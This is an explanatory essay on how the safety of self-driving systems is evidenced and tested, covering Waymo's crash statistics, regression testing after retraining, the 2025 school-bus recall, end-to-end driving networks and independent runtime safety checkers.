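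Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes with an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. This is good evidence against empty cars explaining the whole improvement, but they may still explain some of the reduction in injuries.

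Others object to the human benchmark itself, as in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues also write that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a service "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state safety offices, takes the opposite view. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

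Newer human-driven cars are a somewhat stricter benchmark than all human-driven cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% less frequent than those for all human-driven cars and 90% less frequent than those for recent models with driver-assistance features. Better equipment in the car therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but it would require knowing how many miles they drive.

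These figures apply only to Waymo, on the streets of the cities where it operates. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. Before each release, Waymo argues in its safety case that its cars are safe enough. It doesn't present its crash record as proof of this. A company preparing its first driverless service has no crash record to present alongside its safety case.

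### Deaths, cyclists and smaller groups

Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. Data on human drivers collected by Teoh and colleagues suggest that it may be close to the distance it needs. Human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, which would be about six over Waymo's mileage. A fleet with no more than one fatal crash over that distance would have done better than human drivers with 95% confidence, while a fleet with two would fall just short of that confidence level.

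An average can conceal uncertainty about one group, such as cyclists. In the 50 million miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had three crashes with cyclists that were worth reporting to police. That is 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. A regulator at the time knew that Waymo crashed much less often overall but couldn't rule out that it hit cyclists more than three times as often as human drivers did. By June 2026, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from human drivers. That is reassuring, but the evidence came only after another 220 million miles of driving among cyclists.

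For smaller groups, even that distance isn't enough. Waymo's published categories don't separate wheelchair users or children from other pedestrians. If human drivers injured one wheelchair user per 200 million miles, a fleet would need about 600 million miles without such an injury to show it does better. Before release, a company has to rely on tests that deliberately include these people.

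## What must be tested again after a model is retrained?

Waymo's cars drove their 271.3 million miles on many software versions. A new version may behave differently from the last, so a team has to decide which old test results it can still rely on.

When ordinary code changes, engineers can follow the traceability links from the changed part and repeat only the linked tests, because unconnected code should work as before. This method fails inside a learned module because almost every output depends on the same weights.

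### Why a small change can have effects anywhere

A simplified detector with two weights shows the problem. It measures how upright an object is and how much it looks like something on wheels, each from 0 to 1, and calculates

score = 0.8 × upright − 0.3 × wheels

A shuttle's pedestrian detector multiplies two input values by weights of 0.8 and −0.3, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0.5. A wheelchair user with values of 0.5 and 1 scores 0.1, so the detector misses them. The team adds images of wheelchair users, and retraining changes the second weight from −0.3 to +0.2. The wheelchair user now scores 0.6. But the score of a parked bicycle with values of 0.4 and 1 also rises, from 0.02 to 0.52, and the shuttle starts to brake for parked bicycles, although nobody changed any bicycle images.

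A real network has millions of weights, and labelled bicycles in the training set would make this error less likely. But training reduces the total error over all the examples, so it can remove many old mistakes while introducing a few new ones. A new random seed can also change the results, and a team can measure that effect by retraining on the old data with a new seed and comparing the two versions.

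### A better average with new failures

A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on 10,000 test cases, while 150 cases that used to pass now fail:

| | New version correct | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

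The improvement is real. If the new version were no better, the 400 changed cases would split into about 200 fixes and 200 regressions, give or take 20, and a split of 250 fixes to 150 regressions would be very unlikely.

The vehicle may still have become more dangerous. Suppose 100 of the cases show cyclists at night. The old version recognised 95 of them, and 40 of the regressions fall in this group. The new version recognises at most 60 of the 100, even though its overall score is higher. A team must therefore compare the versions case by case and look for groups of similar cases among the regressions. It can forbid regressions in a list of critical cases and set a limit for each group, since forbidding all regressions would block nearly every update.

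### How much of the old evidence survives?

Koopman and Wagner argued in 2016 that a fix made by changing the training set normally requires complete revalidation, because nobody can show that the change affects only the cases it was meant to fix.

Taken literally, this would rule out relying on mileage. A comparison with human drivers requires 275 million miles without a death. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would have to run one unchanged version for more than two and a half years to cover the distance.

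A modular stack makes the position easier to live with, since retraining the detector doesn't alter the planner.

| Evidence gathered before the detector was retrained | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests of the code around the model | Yes, if the code and its settings are unchanged |
| Detector scores, robustness tests and proofs | No |
| Planner tests with perfect object lists | Yes |
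| Planner tests with errors up to the limits in the interface contract | Yes, if the new detector meets the contract |
| Planner tests with a perception error model | Not as evidence about the new detector, because the model imitates the old one |
| Integration and system tests with real perception output | No |
| The fleet's crash record | Only as evidence about earlier versions and the company's process |

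Teams must repeat the integration tests even if the new detector is better in every respect. Suppose the old detector placed pedestrians 50 cm nearer than they were. Engineers tuning the planner found that keeping 1.5 metres from the reported position left the real gap of 2 metres that they wanted. The new detector reports positions correctly, so the shuttle now passes people at 1.5 metres. A learned planner can learn the same correction from the old detector's output without any engineer knowing. A contract that allowed errors in both directions would have exposed the problem earlier, because the planner would have failed tests in which pedestrians were reported too far away.

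### What developers do instead

Few developers can repeat everything for every update, so they combine cheaper checks.

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that every new version must pass. It usually includes past failures, and in Tesla's data engine it grows with each round of corrections. A network can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI*, by Ullrich and colleagues, describes retraining away from the vehicle, with tests before each installation, as a way to reduce this risk. But a regression set can reveal only losses that its cases cover. If, in one encounter in 1,000, the new version fails where the old one succeeded, a set of 1,000 random encounters has a 37% chance of containing no such case.

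Replaying past incidents in simulation shows whether the new version would avoid them. It is a weak test of whether the underlying fault is fixed, since a version can pass the replay of an incident and still fail when the pedestrian in it walks a little faster.

In silent running, the old version drives while the new one processes the same sensor data. Engineers examine the moments when the two disagree, so they don't need to label everything. In the example with 10,000 cases, they would review the 400 that changed and find the 150 regressions, but they might overlook the 250 that both versions got wrong.

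Silent running is still an open-loop test. Staged release closes the loop by putting the new version in control of a few vehicles first. This limits how many people are exposed to a regression, but a rare regression takes longer to appear in a small group of vehicles.

### How a test set wears out

A test set gradually becomes less informative as the team keeps fixing the failures found with it. Suppose a detector misses 30 pedestrians in a test of 3,000 encounters, a miss rate of 1%. The team studies the misses, collects similar images and retrains until the detector finds all 30. By the formula for clean trials, 3,000 encounters without a miss would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. But the old test now measures how well the team fixed those 30 cases. If retraining eliminated only half of such misses on the road, the true rate is still 0.5%, and a fresh test of 3,000 encounters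 would contain about 15 misses.

The damage can begin even if the team never looks at individual failures. For a single test on 10,000 images, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 1.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. Suppose the team learns only "pass" or "fail" each time and uses the answer to decide what to change next. After 20 tests there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, each of which could have led to a different model. The bound has to cover them all:

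√( ln(2²⁰ / 0.01) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.030

The margin doubles to 3 points. If the team also inspects the failed images, there are so many possible sequences that the formula gives no useful limit.

Keeping two sets of test cases makes sense. Developers can study the regression set as often as they like. A separate group holds the acceptance set, reports little more than the result, and regularly replaces the cases. New recordings from the fleet are a good source of replacements.

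### Waymo's school-bus recall

A change in one module can also expose a previously harmless fault in another. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, describes such a case in 3,067 vehicles. The cars would slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drive on before the bus had finished its stop.

Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking a bus or other priority vehicle, so the car moved on. Waymo doesn't say whether it retrained a model for this release, but the testing problem is the same either way. A unit test of the new predictions might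 have shown an improvement, and a planner test that used the old ones would have passed. Catching the fault required a closed-loop test with the new predictions, in which a bus stood still for a minute and the car had to wait.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. They changed the software so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over not blocking other vehicles. After validating the fix, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

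A staged release in August would probably not have caught the problem. The 12 citations fell within about seven weeks. By NHTSA's figure, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in that time, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had received the new version first, those cars would have had about one citation every 12 weeks. Internal monitoring would have detected more events than the police did, but only while schools were open.

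#### What recurred

On 20 November, Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are ambiguous evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The later violations are clearer evidence. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation as of 1 December. It then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January.

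At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car's software sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix could have worked perfectly and still not prevented this. Regression tests of the driving software alone would not have exposed the problem, so the tests also have to include the remote staff and the question they receive.

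Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, doubts that the recall report explains the earlier violations either, because many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. If he is right, there were several faults, and Waymo repaired the one it had identified. He also argues that most of Waymo's past mileage is weak evidence about the current software, because other versions drove it. The recall supports this argument, since the cars lost an ability they'd had before. But Waymo's rate of injury crashes stayed far below the human benchmark across many releases, which is some evidence that its process catches most of the regressions that could injure people.

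#### The inquiry in 2026

The NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA hasn't yet reached a finding.

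Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it made them much rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. Outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). A fair rate would also require the number of stopped school buses that the cars met, which NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo in December 2025 to provide for every vehicle.

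Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March. At the previous autumn's rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 over that period, which included roughly 20 weeks of school. If the cameras on Austin's buses were still working as before, this is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show whether the software, the remote staff or some other change was responsible.

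The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours until it could guarantee compliance, and Waymo declined. Koopman recommended treating stopped school buses as outside the ODD until Waymo had proved a fix. In two recalls in 2026, Waymo did restrict its service while still developing the software remedies. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after finding that cars might drive into standing water, according to NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving when cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones on freeways, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall.

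## What is left of the V when one network both perceives and plans?

The school-bus fault appeared when one module's new predictions reached an older feature of the planner. An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands, so it has no boundary between prediction and planning. Testers therefore have no object list to compare with the ground truth, and they can't test the planner by giving it a perfect list.

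### From separate modules to one network

"End-to-end" can refer to a network's design or only to its training. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo uses the term for the training, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. In this sense, an error in the final path leads to corrections throughout the network, including the weights that process the camera images, even if the network consists of several modules. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the main attraction is that perception and planning improve together. A detector trained alone gets no signal that a pedestrian ahead matters more than a car parked behind.

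Some jointly trained designs keep readable intermediate outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats UniAD, a research model, as the turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan. Its parts exchange queries, sets of learned numbers that each represent something in the scene. Engineers can decode a query into a box with a class and a speed, but the planner uses the numbers themselves. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes ParaDrive, another research model, as training perception, prediction and planning side by side and running only the planning part in the car. ParaDrive's plan is therefore not computed from its readable outputs.

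Commercial developers have adopted both kinds of design:

| Developer | Driving model | Readable outputs | Separate safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | One network from cameras to actions | Optional, for training and debugging | None mentioned in its 2025 technical talk |
| Waymo | Large modules with joint training | Objects, their attributes and a road map | A validation layer checks every path |
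| Wayve | One network for the whole driving task | Not specified | A "safety expert sub-system", not explained |
| NVIDIA | An end-to-end stack | Written explanations from a larger model used in training | A conventional safety stack in parallel |

In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's AI chief, Elluswamy (2025), says the network driving its cars no longer detects vehicles or road boundaries as an explicit step. Version 14 adds navigation and routing to the network, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025). Electrek reported that an earlier version had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. By early 2026, Tesla was running robotaxis in Austin without a safety monitor on board.

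Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes modules that exchange learned numbers and produce compact, readable descriptions of the scene. The British company Wayve planned to start robotaxi trials with Uber in 2026, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor. Nissan expects to deliver its first model with Wayve's software in the 2027 fiscal year (Just Auto's *Nissan, Wayve agree to co-develop AI-based ProPilot*).

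Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's driving software, used in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, pairs an end-to-end stack with a conventional one. NVIDIA's published Alpamayo models serve as teacher models for the smaller models that run in cars, but don't run in cars themselves.

### What happens to each test level

| Test level | What testers can still do | What they lose |
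|---|---|---|
| Unit | Run the whole network on recorded sensor data and check its path; test the surrounding code conventionally | Separate scores for perception and planning |
| Integration | Join the network to its sensors, route input, steering controller and safety checker | Contracts and injected errors between perception and planning |
| System | Drive the whole vehicle in simulation, on a track and on the road | An easy way to trace a failure to a module |
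| Acceptance | Apply the same criteria to the finished vehicle | Evidence about modules to support the safety case |

The smallest unit that testers can run is now the whole network. They can still give it an image and check whether the path stays within an envelope, but the result is harder to interpret. If the shuttle waits behind a parked van, the network may have failed to detect the gap beside the van or treated it as too narrow.

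An interface contract needs quantities with a stable meaning, such as distance from the front bumper in metres. Engineers could record the numbers passed between two layers in the middle of the network, but those numbers have no units or permitted ranges. After retraining, the same pedestrian may produce completely different numbers, and a test built on the old recording would be useless.

Developers therefore rely more on system tests, and each test is more demanding to run. A conventional planner needs only a list of objects at every step of a simulation, while an end-to-end model needs images from every camera. Tesla trained another network to generate these images as eight 5-megapixel video streams at 36 frames a second. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, calls evaluation the hardest of the challenges he describes. Some existing tools still work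 because they need only the vehicles' movements. Naziri and Stocco, for example, used their search for near misses on both modular and end-to-end systems.

### The case for removing the interface

Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning is "very ill-defined" and can lose critical information. His example is a puddle on a two-way road, where the car should avoid the puddle but also stay out of the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the cameras have a clear view. If the planner receives only a list of objects, that list may leave out the size of the puddle and the quality of the view, and a programmer would have to anticipate every such detail.

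He also shows a clip of a car that starts to spin on a motorway. The Tesla behind it brakes at about 4 m/s² before the spinning car hits the barrier and bounces back. In a modular stack, the prediction module would need to recognise the unusual rotation and have a way to report it. Tesla chose these clips, so they show what the network can do but not how reliably.

The argument is sound for faults in messages. If perception and planning exchange no messages, no message can arrive in the wrong units or coordinates, and no rule can discard a pedestrian's history before it reaches the planner, as a rule in Uber's software did.

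It is weaker for lost information, because a network can also lose information internally, where testers are less likely to notice. Giving the planner more information isn't always better. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing the scene description before it reached the planner made closed-loop driving much more robust. One possible reason is that irrelevant details can mislead a planner. A network that imitates human drivers may learn to slow down near a particular building because drivers in the recordings often did so there. A planner that receives only information about road users and lanes can't learn that mistake.

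The interfaces between the network and the rest of the system also remain. The controller still has to interpret the path correctly, and a remote assistant can still give a wrong answer about a school bus.

### The case for keeping parts that testers can check

A modular stack gives a safety case a natural structure, because a reviewer can challenge each side of an interface contract separately. With a single network, the main claim is that the network drives safely, and most of the evidence comes from observing how it drives.

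Rare failures are also harder to test for. A team can run a conventional planner through hundreds of thousands of object lists with fairly little compute, and keep the results when it retrains the detector. After retraining an end-to-end model, the team has to retest perception and planning together.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) similarly argues against pure end-to-end systems, because it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with the companies it is criticising. Its low crash rate doesn't prove its argument, because its cars also have lidar, detailed maps and a validation layer, and no comparable fleet has driven without them.

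The loss of unit tests and contracts for learned perception is also limited, because they leave gaps themselves. With a modular safety case, though, a reviewer can find some of these gaps before the vehicle drives, which matters most for failures too rare to appear in a test fleet.

### Do intermediate outputs reflect what drives the plan?

A compromise is to train the network end to end but keep readable outputs as test points. Waymo can check whether its perception module has found every object in a scene. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes safety checks that run alongside its Alpamayo model, which also generates an explanation of each manoeuvre. NVIDIA argues that the explanation and the path together help developers tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. It also says the explanations can support safety work under ISO/PAS 8800.

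A test point is useful only if the plan depends on it. Suppose the shuttle's network has one branch that lists objects and another that plans, both working from the same internal numbers. The first branch may list a pedestrian correctly while the second plans a path through that pedestrian, so even a perfect score for the list would be weak evidence that the shuttle drives well.

A network's intermediate output can agree with its plan even if the plan doesn't depend on it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that merely matches the action from reasoning that causes it. To show that the intermediate output affects the plan, testers have to change that output and measure whether the plan changes.

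#### Deleting objects

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on SparseDrive, an end-to-end model whose planner receives a set of numbers for each detected road user. In 81 recorded frames, they blanked out one road user at a time and recalculated the path. They used position, speed and class to decide which road users could physically affect the car.

On average, a relevant road user influenced the path 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, which is good evidence that SparseDrive's detections matter to its plan. But in some individual frames, an irrelevant road user shifted the path as much as a relevant one. The method also takes road users' positions and speeds from SparseDrive's own perception, so it can't assess the effect of a pedestrian the network never detected.

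#### Rewriting explanations

Written explanations are less dependable. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied models that write an explanation and then produce a path. They edited a model's explanation, left the images unchanged and measured how far the path moved on average. They then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording from that average. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives results for three models on the same set of real driving events.

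| Model | Shift when the explanation is deleted | Shift when its decision is rewritten | Shift when the cameras are blanked | Paths that end on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's explanations usually match its path, but changing the stated decision has little effect on where the car goes. An explanation can therefore accurately describe the manoeuvre without causing it. In Alpamayo-1.5, the wording has more influence on the path, but only a fifth as much as the cameras, and the path ended on the stated side in fewer than half the cases.

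That last result may overstate how often the Alpamayo models' paths contradict their explanations. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the side on which the path ended, but the explanations often describe a small move around an obstacle. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a point 50 metres ahead is already 2.5 metres to one side. A car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend, as its explanation says, could therefore still end up to the right and be counted as contradicting it.

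When the researchers erased an object from the images, the new explanations stopped mentioning it, which suggests that they reflect the scene. But the path didn't always change to match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would move right to pass a stopped truck. After the researchers erased the truck, the new explanation included a reason to move left, but the path stayed about the same.

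Other researchers disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's explanations affect its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration, and found no measurable influence on the model's path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites another benchmark, VLADriveBench, which found that the model's reasoning does shape its actions. A manufacturer can't settle this from published results, especially if its cars run a smaller model trained by a larger one, so it has to repeat the test on the version it installs. Until then, explanations can help with debugging but shouldn't count as evidence in a safety case.

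### A separate safety checker

If testers can't verify the learned planner, they can put a simpler module between it and the brakes. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner recommended a monitor/actuator pair. The "actuator" is the module that does the main job, here the learned planner. The monitor checks each of the planner's outputs and shuts the function down if one is unsafe.

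Under ISO 26262, engineers can then assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor and weaker ones to the planner. For this to work, the monitor must catch every dangerous output, and engineers must be able to detect a broken monitor before it is needed. The monitor can be much simpler than the planner because it only has to recognise an unsafe path, not find the best one. Engineers can write a specification for it, review its code and calculate the expected result of every unit test, so they can develop it with an ordinary V.

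A moving vehicle without a driver needs a backup that can bring it to a controlled stop, because shutting down is not enough. The backup needs its own tests, as the Cruise crash showed.

#### The distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules that a checker can apply. Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017. One rule gives the minimum distance to a vehicle ahead:

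*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the following car and *v*₂ is the speed of the car ahead. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at *a* during its response time *t* and then brakes only at *b*, while the car ahead brakes at its hardest, *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the car ahead travels. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

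Suppose both cars travel at 10 m/s, with *t* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s²:

*d* = 5 + 0.25 + 15.125 − 6.25 ≈ 14.1 metres

If the learned plan would bring the car within 12 metres of the car ahead, the checker rejects it and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. As long as both cars stay within the assumed limits, the follower can't hit the car ahead. The manufacturer still has to choose those limits. If the car ahead might brake at 10 m/s², the minimum rises to 15.4 metres. Very cautious limits leave gaps so large that other drivers keep moving into them.

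### Does the checker also need correct perception?

The main objection to a checker is that it gets the distance and the speeds from perception. If perception reports the car ahead at 13 m/s when it is actually travelling at 10 m/s, the formula gives a minimum gap of 9.8 metres, and the checker accepts that gap even though it is more than 4 metres too short. If perception misses the car, the checker doesn't check the gap at all.

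Engineers can allow for small errors with a margin, but no margin helps when perception misses an object. Suppose a contract limits errors to 50 cm in distance and 1 m/s in speed. If a car is reported at 10 m/s, the checker uses 9 m/s to calculate a minimum distance of 15.3 metres, then adds 50 cm to get 15.8 metres.

A better reply is to give the checker its own sensors and an easier task, such as detecting obstacles of any kind without learned software. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the checker in 1 of every 1,000. If the failures are independent, both miss it in 1 of every 10 million encounters. But if the checker misses a tenth of the obstacles the network misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the rate is 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher.

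A checker's independence therefore matters. Waymo describes its validation layer as separate and says it tests every path against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer is "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning, so conventional verification can't cover all of it. The model that produces the path also produces signals for validating it, so an error in that model could affect both. Waymo hasn't explained how much the layer relies on those signals.

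*Drive the Thoughts* proposes a different check, which compares a model's written reasoning with its planned path while the car is driving. This could catch a mismatch, such as when the reasoning is that the car should stop but the path continues. It can't catch a missed pedestrian if neither the reasoning nor the path accounts for them.

A simple checker can also intervene too often. Lidar may register spray or a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle. In late 2025, Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week. If a checker braked hard for no reason once every 100 kilometres, a fleet that size would do so about 32,000 times a week. Uber introduced its one-second braking delay in response to the same problem. If a team makes its checker less sensitive to avoid needless braking, it has to measure again how many real obstacles the checker misses.

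Ordinary driving is a poor test of the checker, because the network rarely produces a dangerous path. Testers can replace the network with a planner designed to drive at obstacles and count how often the checker stops it. They should also run the checker on recordings of encounters in which the network failed, since that is when the vehicle depends on the checker. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the tests of a checker with its own sensors, but it can change which encounters the network fails in.
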